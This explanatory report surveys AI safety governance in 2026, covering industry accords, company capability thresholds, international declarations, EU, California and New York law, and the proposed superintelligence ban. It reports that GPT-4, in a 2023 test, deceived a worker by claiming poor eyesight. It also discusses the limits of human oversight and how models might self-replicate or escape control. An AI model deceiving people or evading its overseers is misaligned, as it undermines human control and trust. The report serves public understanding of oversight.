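David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said Amodei's call for a slowdown looked like "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage. Large companies can afford rules that would ruin small ones. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million spends half. Trump, by contrast, doubted that any industry would sincerely ask for rules that might bankrupt it.

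Rules can avoid much of this by applying only to the most capable models or the biggest companies. Amodei's motives also don't affect whether his proposal would reduce the risk, though a desire for competitive advantage would be a good reason to have someone else draft the details. Leaving the industry unregulated doesn't keep large companies out of politics either. One expert consulted by Saeri and colleagues thought the race itself makes the biggest companies lobby harder for deregulation or for standards they have written themselves.

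Rules can also concentrate power in government. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause might require a strong apparatus of control and push the world in a totalitarian direction. An exemption for national security could move AI from companies to armies, with less public oversight. Courts, independent regulators and laws that expire unless renewed would reduce these dangers. These checks would protect people better under a modest law than under a worldwide ban, which would need inspectors to track powerful computers everywhere. But power can also concentrate without new rules. In Saeri and colleagues' survey, the centralisation of power was one of the five risks that stayed above 10% even with practical safeguards.

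### Whether existing law is enough

The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model laws for state legislators, wants states to apply their existing laws to AI. Its 2026 guide, described in Power 107's *ALEC urges states to adopt ‘light-touch’ AI regulation*, says that laws against fraud and discrimination often apply whatever technology someone uses. It also warns against regulating on the basis of "science-fiction narratives". Sacks similarly argues that companies have an incentive to prevent harm, because a company whose AI enabled a damaging cyberattack could face huge product liability claims.

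Existing law is often enough for ordinary harms. A lender that uses AI to discriminate is still breaking discrimination law, so a second law may add only paperwork. Liability is less suited to catastrophes because it makes companies pay after the harm is done. No company could pay for 10 million deaths, and after human extinction nobody would be alive to sue. Compulsory insurance would make companies pay for some of the risk in advance, but insurers' funds are limited too.

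*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) raises the further problem that both liability and regulation may be too slow if AI advances quickly. This weakens the case for relying on existing law, but also the third premise, because a new law may be out of date by the time it takes effect.

The council's own model "Right to Compute Act" would allow a government to restrict the lawful use of technology if the restriction is narrow and serves a compelling interest. Preventing mass death would surely count as a compelling interest. Supporters of an AI safety law would then have to show that the danger is real and that the law is no broader than necessary.

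## Ethical principles and voluntary commitments

AI companies and governments have adopted many rules for AI that no court enforces. An *ethical norm* is a shared standard of right conduct, such as the rule that scientists don't invent data. It can apply across borders, take effect the day people adopt it, and be stricter than any law a legislature would pass. It can also cover conduct that is hard to define in a statute, such as taking an employee's warning seriously. Specialists use the term *soft governance* for guidance, disclosure and voluntary promises, and *hard governance* for legal duties that the state enforces.

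A norm is weaker than a law when someone breaks it. Courts decide what a law means and the state punishes people who break it, but a company that adopts a norm usually decides for itself what the norm means, and may lose only staff, customers or its reputation if it breaks it.

| Form of norm | Who adopts it | Who interprets it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles for designers | Researchers and executives, as individuals | Each signatory | Criticism from peers |
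| Company policy | One company | The same company | The company corrects its conduct or rewrites the policy |
| Agreement between firms and government | Companies and officials | Mostly the companies and their auditors | Bad publicity, or perhaps a charge of deceiving the public |
| International declaration | Governments, sometimes with companies | Each signatory | Diplomatic embarrassment |

### Which norms answer the fear of being surpassed

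Fairness and privacy would matter even if AI never became more capable than the software that scores loan applications. Three other norms matter much more because AI may surpass people: humans should stay in control, they should be able to correct or stop a system, and developers should show that a system is safe before making a more capable one.

Researchers drew up the 23 Asilomar principles in January 2017 at a Californian conference organised by the Future of Life Institute. Two concern privacy. Another is that "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and one is that systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves must be subject to strict safety and control measures. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk signed the principles, and California's legislature endorsed them in a 2018 resolution that created no duties. One principle is that teams should cooperate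 to avoid cutting corners on safety, but it doesn't define what counts as cutting corners, so it would be hard to prove that any signatory had broken it.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021, with the support of 193 member states. Most of it concerns problems that existing software can cause, such as discrimination and surveillance. But it says people may hand over control to AI only in limited contexts, that they stay responsible when they do, and that "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". The United States was not a member at the time.

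### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. It covers *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

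- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The clause on hacking fits the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier. But none of the four layers sets a level of ability at which a company must stop, or gives anyone outside the company the power to stop it. A company could comply fully while training a model that surpasses people, as long as its controls were "operating as intended".

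Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have a motive to expose one another's failures, but they can't see inside one another's laboratories.

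National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the document imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and doesn't say what an auditor must test. The companies can choose their own auditors, which Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes because it avoids slow government licensing. But an auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until shortly before it collapsed in 2001, even though accountants, unlike AI auditors so far, had professional standards and licences to lose.

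The accord may still have some legal effect. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against firms that deceive the public, might punish a company that publicly promises these controls and doesn't provide them. A similar arrangement worked well in the models of AI races described earlier, where only developers who broke a promise to be safe were penalized. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising little, and nearly any company could say it had kept a promise of "robust internal controls."

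### From company principles to capability thresholds

Some company principles are too general to break. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) hopes for a world in which people's potential, agency and fulfilment greatly increase, and it is hard to think of a product launch that would clearly violate that hope. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy that OpenAI wrote for itself and can change, is much more specific. It sets *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a stated safety duty begins to apply. A model that could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that could open entirely new routes also needs them during development.

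OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values and made faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and the new version drops much of the older, detailed advice on style. This is sensible, since no list of instructions can be complete. But it also means that the model increasingly applies the norm meant to control it, and OpenAI can only check afterwards how well it did.

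On November 30, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed norms for the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The limits would rise as safeguards improve and as people become more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each threshold, and the first threshold would concern how well people can monitor a model, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI also said it would forgo superintelligence if building it meant people gave up control of their future.

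OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. Perplexity is e to the power of L, where L is the average loss over the text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks new abilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. That is a perplexity of about 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

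A numerical limit makes it harder to argue that the limit doesn't apply, but perplexity has serious faults as a limit. Exame notes that laboratories use different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured at the first stage. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. He hasn't said where the first limit should be, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Perplexity also can't show how capable a model is relative to people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even quite small language models were already better than people at guessing the next token.

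Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed his proposal to legislators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but thinks developers must slow down enough to proceed safely. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles:

- Companies assess risks when they start training a frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release.
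- A government body or an approved third party tests and audits models, and officials can halt release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators get access close to that of an employee.
- Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Officials can block a model that reaches a given level of ability without matching safety and security.

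The waiting period is meant to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four such generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. This would barely slow a company that takes a year to build each generation, but it would greatly slow one whose AI could do it in a week. The rule has a loophole, because a series of small improvements might never include a model that counts as "much more capable".

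Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow 26 generations a year. It also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the 14-day wait could grow over time. The delay is a real disadvantage for a company with close competitors. But Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei recommends for everyone, which suggests that a company will limit itself only so much when its rivals have made no commitments.

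Amodei thinks good practices can spread without a law. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic's race to set the best example is also a race to superintelligence, which pushes rivals to hurry too. The objection is strongest if, as thezvi thinks, even the best current practice is woefully inadequate.

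### International declarations

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on September 21, 2026. It says "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. The call had 22 signatories two days later, but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that neither the United States nor China had signed and that the text sets no capability thresholds.

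On November 9, nine national leaders and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a more detailed text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It names loss of control as a risk and commits developers to mechanisms that can shut down a model, even during training and internal use. This commitment covers only operations "within their control", so it doesn't apply to a model that has copied itself elsewhere or one whose files anyone can download. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, although all three had signed Trump's accord.

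The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
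- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first addresses the fear of losing control most directly, while the last would be worth having even if AI never surpassed human intelligence. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

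The institute's own assessment makes the first guardrail hard to satisfy. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. If developers had to prove such systems safe before building them, they would have to stop until someone found better techniques. It is unclear from the four guardrails whether Burnham would accept that.

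In *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, Turobov (2025) describes the non-binding AI principles the G20 agreed on in 2019 and finds no language of race or rivalry about AI in 71 official documents. This may show that G20 members can cooperate on AI, or only that non-binding principles are easy to sign. The United States stayed away from the 2025 summit and declined to join its declaration, which called for "human-centered" AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

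American and Chinese statements matter more than most because the two countries lead in AI. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that their officials pledged further talks on AI safety on September 20, and Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline to China for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and, according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", while Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no written statement of this from the talks.

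In November 2024 the White House announced that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This norm is easier to interpret because it covers one decision that a leader may never make.

### What "humans must remain in control" requires

The phrase doesn't specify which humans. It would cover one person commanding an obedient superintelligence, or a government using AI to censor its citizens. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham says elected governments serving the public should shape AI's future, which adds a principle about who should hold power.

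Downing Street's first guardrail divides control into obedience, noticing a fault and stepping in. One of these can exist without the others. A clerk who must approve 3,000 of an AI system's decisions an hour has 1.2 seconds for each, so the clerk can step in but has almost no chance of noticing a fault, and the approval mainly identifies whom to blame. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of some 300,000 claims that they refused over two months, after a computer system had flagged them. Cigna disputed the account.

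The clerk would do better to study one decision a minute, chosen at random, and let the others through. In an eight-hour day that is 480 out of 24,000. If 1% of the decisions are bad, and the clerk recognises a bad one on reading it, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^480, or about 99%. But if only one decision that day is disastrous, the chance of catching it is 480/24,000, or 2%. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a persistent fault, but it will probably miss a rare catastrophe. To prevent rare catastrophes, the people in charge would have to decide in advance on the few actions, such as deleting backups, that the system may never take without unhurried human review.

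The other hard case is when a person has plenty of time but can't follow the system's reasons. People can still be in control in this case. A mathematician can use a computer to check a proof without knowing how an AI found it, and airline passengers rely on engineers who understand the engines. The difficulty arises when nobody understands the reasons or can check the result before acting on it.

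Suppose an AI system that runs a national power grid recommends cutting off a city for an hour to prevent a wider collapse. The operator can refuse, but if no engineer can follow the system's analysis, she has no way to know when she should. If the system has usually been right, she will probably agree, because refusing risks the whole country's electricity. A second AI system could check the first, though it might share the same faults. Altman and Brockman propose keeping AI from moving too far beyond people's understanding, which would mean giving up whatever a more capable system could have done. The alternative is to keep the grid simple enough, and the engineers practised enough, that they can run it without the AI.

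By these tests, people control a system if they choose its aims and limits, can notice a serious fault in time, and can stop the system without unacceptable losses. A declaration that included these conditions would be easier to violate than a general commitment to control, and governments might be more reluctant to sign it.

### Whether voluntary norms delay the law

Campaigners have long suspected that voluntary norms are a substitute for law. At Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which encourages developers to be transparent and accountable. In Context's *Britain's AI Summit*, Clara Maguire, who ran a journalism non-profit, objected to letting companies report to world leaders on their own voluntary commitments, saying "This is not how regulation works". Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*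 reports that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, thought governments should understand AI before rushing to regulate it. Britain still had no general AI law three years later.

That sequence doesn't prove that the declaration caused the delay, because a norm delays a law only if the law would otherwise have passed. The charge is more plausible in Britain, where a government with a majority can pass most bills it wants, than in the United States, where Trump opposed broad restrictions on AI before and after the accord.

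Amodei replies that laws take time while AI advances quickly, so companies should set standards in parallel with legislation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan to have evaluators work inside AI companies and check whether the companies do what they claim. Anthropic adopted the practice, the accord included a related commitment to outside evaluators, and by November Amodei was proposing it as a legal requirement. Company safety policies also went from voluntary practice to legal requirement, and California now requires large developers to publish theirs. Voluntary norms can thus provide the content of laws, and legislators can learn from experience with them which rules are practical.

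But companies that supply the content also choose what to leave out. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI proposed international technical standards that governments could write into their laws, but said these were not meant as a system of licences, compulsory pre-release checks or model approval. A legislature that started from OpenAI's draft would get common measurements and incident reports. Amodei's principles would provide these too, and would also let officials stop a company's training.

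The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time", but sets no date or condition for doing so. A date would help, because voluntary restraint puts the companies that practise it at a disadvantage. OpenAI said its pause in September had a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

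## Binding rules, from safety reports to a ban

Binding rules take some decisions about AI away from the developer, and some take more than others. Under a disclosure law, the company still decides what to build but has to tell others about it. Under a licensing law, officials decide whether to allow each model. Under a ban, legislators have already prohibited the model, however well it does on tests.

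Justifying a stricter rule usually requires accepting more of the five premises in the argument about superhuman AI. The premises are that AI can surpass people in most domains, that it may do so soon, that it could gain power over people, that developers can't reliably choose or verify its aims, and that a failure might be irreversible.

| Tool | Who decides whether a model goes ahead | What the tool relies on | What it can do without |
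|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | The developer | Developers know of dangers that outsiders can't see | All five premises |
| Required risk assessment | The developer, after a set procedure | Tests can reveal a grave danger in time | AI that exceeds people |
| Independent testing | The developer or an official, using an outsider's results | Developers can't or won't check their own models well enough | AI that exceeds people |
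| Licensing | An official | Some failures are too grave to put right afterwards | AI that exceeds people |
| Pause | Nobody, until new rules exist | Dangerous systems may arrive before the rules do | Proof that nobody can ever control superintelligence |
| Prohibition | Nobody | Superintelligence would be too dangerous whoever built it | A short timetable |

The danger of misuse is enough to justify rules up to licensing. A government worried only about terrorists using a chatbot that obeys them could reasonably require tests before release. The case for a pause depends much more on when superintelligence might arrive. If it is 50 years away, regulators can write their rules while development continues.

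The case for a permanent ban doesn't depend on superintelligence being close, because outlawing a machine that nobody can build does little harm as long as the definition doesn't cover ordinary software. But if developers might one day learn to control superintelligence, it would make more sense to ban it only until they do, as the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* proposes. Supporting a permanent ban means assuming either that they never will or that even an obedient superintelligence would give its owner too much power. Legislators can still repeal the ban if they change their minds.

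### Loss of control in European, Californian and New York law

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most capable general-purpose models. Each law sets a *computing threshold*, measured by the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
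| Who has the heaviest duties | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours |
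| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The EU Act's binding articles on these models define systemic risk broadly, as large-scale harm to things such as public health, safety or fundamental rights, and don't mention loss of control. An explanatory recital refers more specifically to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and to models that copy themselves or train other models.

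The code of practice that accompanies the Act, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible sources. A signatory must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test the model, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. The company makes that judgement itself, but it sends its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, so it must show another way that it complies with the Act.

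California's law covers both loss of control and misuse, neither of which requires a model more intelligent than people. It addresses the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

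SB 53 lets each large developer set its own capability thresholds. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework, which makes voluntary promises legally binding. As with the White House accord, a company can lower its risk of a fine by promising little, and a $1 million fine would barely affect the largest developers. For a company with $4 billion in revenue, that fine would be 0.025% of revenue, while the EU's 3% fine would be $120 million.

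California nearly had a much stricter law, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down fully. The bill would also have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required yearly outside audits. Newsom objected that a law based on size and cost could give a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also uses a size threshold, but its requirements above that threshold are mostly paperwork. Newsom has since moved somewhat closer to supporting outside checks. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that in September he ordered officials to speed up a separate law on independent oversight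 of AI companies.

New York's law lost its strictest rule in a similar way. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) describes the RAISE Act as prohibiting the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the Act defined as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. That prohibition was in the version legislators passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after legislative leaders agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended Act relies on publication and reporting instead.

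### Washington's attempts to override the states

Congress can *preempt*, or override, state laws, but it has not done so for AI safety. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's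 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that neither the president nor the commission has this power. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a court could still strike one down for conflicting with an existing federal statute.

Political pressure has done more than legal argument to weaken or block state AI laws. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. His bill passed a House committee without dissent, but the White House told the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and that the bill was "unfixable". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*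 (2026), the bill died in the senate, and Fiefia later beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by more than two to one.

Technology companies complain that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, argued that states may define AI products differently and that the costs fall most heavily on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, but the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

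The complaint is a weak argument against rules about catastrophic risk. Hayden counted 276 state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 that concern AI in some way, but only 33 of them, in 12 states, contained rules specifically for developers or users of AI. Many of those rules concern chatbots or discrimination. California and New York have nearly identical thresholds for frontier models, and their heaviest duties don't apply to small companies.

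### What Sanders and Casar would ban and pause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act includes nearly every tool in the table. It would temporarily halt advanced AI development, then require licenses for it, and permanently ban superintelligence.

The pause in the House version would begin at a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which the secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. According to The Standard, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, or release one that wasn't already released. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model. Read literally, the rule would stop a hospital from adapting an existing large model to its records, and would stop a developer from using further training to remove a dangerous behavior it had just discovered.

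The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. The Department of Homeland Security opened about two months after Congress created it in November 2002, but it took over existing agencies. This department could take longer because it would have to recruit experts whom AI companies pay very well. A president could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly appointing people who would write lenient rules.

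After the pause, companies would submit a plan before developing an advanced system and need approval before releasing it. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, therefore calls the bill a permit system and adds that companies would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide).

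The permanent ban covers developing, acquiring, distributing and deploying superintelligence. It applies to AI that exceeds people across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, and the department would supervise the destruction of any such system. That would work if the system were still under human control, but one that had escaped would be much harder to destroy.

The bill also restricts systems with "precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the abilities to deceive people, to help design weapons and to modify their own functions. Deception is a difficult criterion to apply because language models could already deceive people years ago. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight to get a worker to solve a visual puzzle for it. The department would have to decide how skilful or persistent a model's deception must be for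 the restrictions to apply. If a single lie were enough, the ban would cover many products already on sale.

People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. Tom's Guide reports that the prison sentences would apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals who don't belong to a company. Others could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years. Under what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a company could lose its authorisation to operate and the intellectual property and assets involved.

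These penalties are meant to stop anyone from trying even once, which fits the premise that failure might be irreversible. But they would deter only people who expected the department to find out. They would also frighten cautious developers more than reckless ones, since a manager who can't tell what counts as "most domains" will stay well below that threshold.

### The FRONTIER Act as a rival

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, is much less restrictive. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill, and deals with risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Its supporters therefore don't need to believe that superintelligence is possible, only that large models may do serious harm and that outsiders know too little about them.

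The two sponsors had circulated a broader draft in June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office lists catastrophic risk, critical safety incidents and independent verification organisations among the draft's defined terms. These terms describe an auditing system in which outsiders check the developer's work.

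The quarrel over the FRONTIER Act is mostly about whether it should override state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the three areas it covers, so California could lose much of its power to strengthen SB 53. In November, after the Democrats won the House, Trahan published a revised outline that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one, making the federal law a minimum standard, or *floor*. Somebody would have to decide which law protects people more, which is hard when one requires faster reports and the other more thorough audits. Trahan has not yet released the full text of the revised bill.

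A bill by a Republican and a Democrat is more likely to pass than Sanders and Casar's, but it would do much less about the danger Sanders and Casar fear. A developer could still build a superintelligence after publishing its risks and passing its audit. Someone who thinks nobody could control such a system would see little use in an accurate report about it. The bill's supporters could reply that the reports have to come first because nobody can sensibly license or ban what they can't observe.

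Common Dreams describes an even weaker alternative, the bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines on deploying AI agents safely.

### Reception and prospects in the next Congress

Some employees of AI companies have endorsed the ban. In a statement of support quoted by ABC News, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". That is a reason to support the bill even if disaster is unlikely. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

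Brendan Steinhauser, who campaigns against dangerous AI as head of the Alliance for Secure AI, said in a statement that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary", according to Roll Call. Casar said others, including people in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

In November the bill was still in committee in both houses. It expires with the current Congress in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Sanders plans several AI bills for next year and wants a ban on superintelligence, according to *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026). Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The House majority is enough to pass a bill if the party votes together. Most bills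 need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so the sponsors would need every Democrat and four Republicans.

President Trump could then veto the bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of those voting in each house to override him. If everyone voted, that would be 290 representatives and 67 senators, so at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives would have to vote with all the Democrats. But Wilkins considers it uncertain whether moderate Democrats will support the ban.

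Trump has written that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, but he uses the phrase for AI in general, so it's unclear what he thinks of machines that surpass people. His Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing before the release of new models. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that an order he signed in June set up a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release. Sanders still hopes to persuade him, telling McQue that Trump "changes his mind every day."

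On these numbers, the ban is very unlikely to become law in 2027. Other parts of the bill might do better. Democratic senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants a technical agency with powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies can sell them. His proposal resembles the bill's licensing system without the pause or the ban. A new committee devoted to AI could also help, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take over some of their work.

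### One developer under each rule

Imagine a company called Tarn, which has its headquarters in San Francisco, $4 billion in annual revenue, and customers in New York and the EU. It is training a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on 20 trillion tokens of text. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, so Tarn will need

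6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

Halfway through, the model completes 40% of a set of AI research tasks without help. Tarn's published framework sets a threshold of 50%. If a model scores above that, Tarn won't use it to build its successor until stronger safeguards are in place.

California's law lets the training continue. Tarn has to follow its framework and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. If the model reaches 52%, Tarn must stop using it to build a successor or risk a fine. Tarn could also raise the threshold to 70% if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. New York's rules will be much the same from January.

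In the EU, Tarn should have notified the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would pass 10²⁵ operations, in practice around the start of training. It must evaluate the model and reduce its risks. If Tarn has signed the code, it must also judge whether the risk of losing control is acceptable before going further, and explain that judgement to the AI Office before selling the model in Europe. The Commission's position would be weaker if Tarn never offered the model in Europe and used it only in its own laboratory in California.

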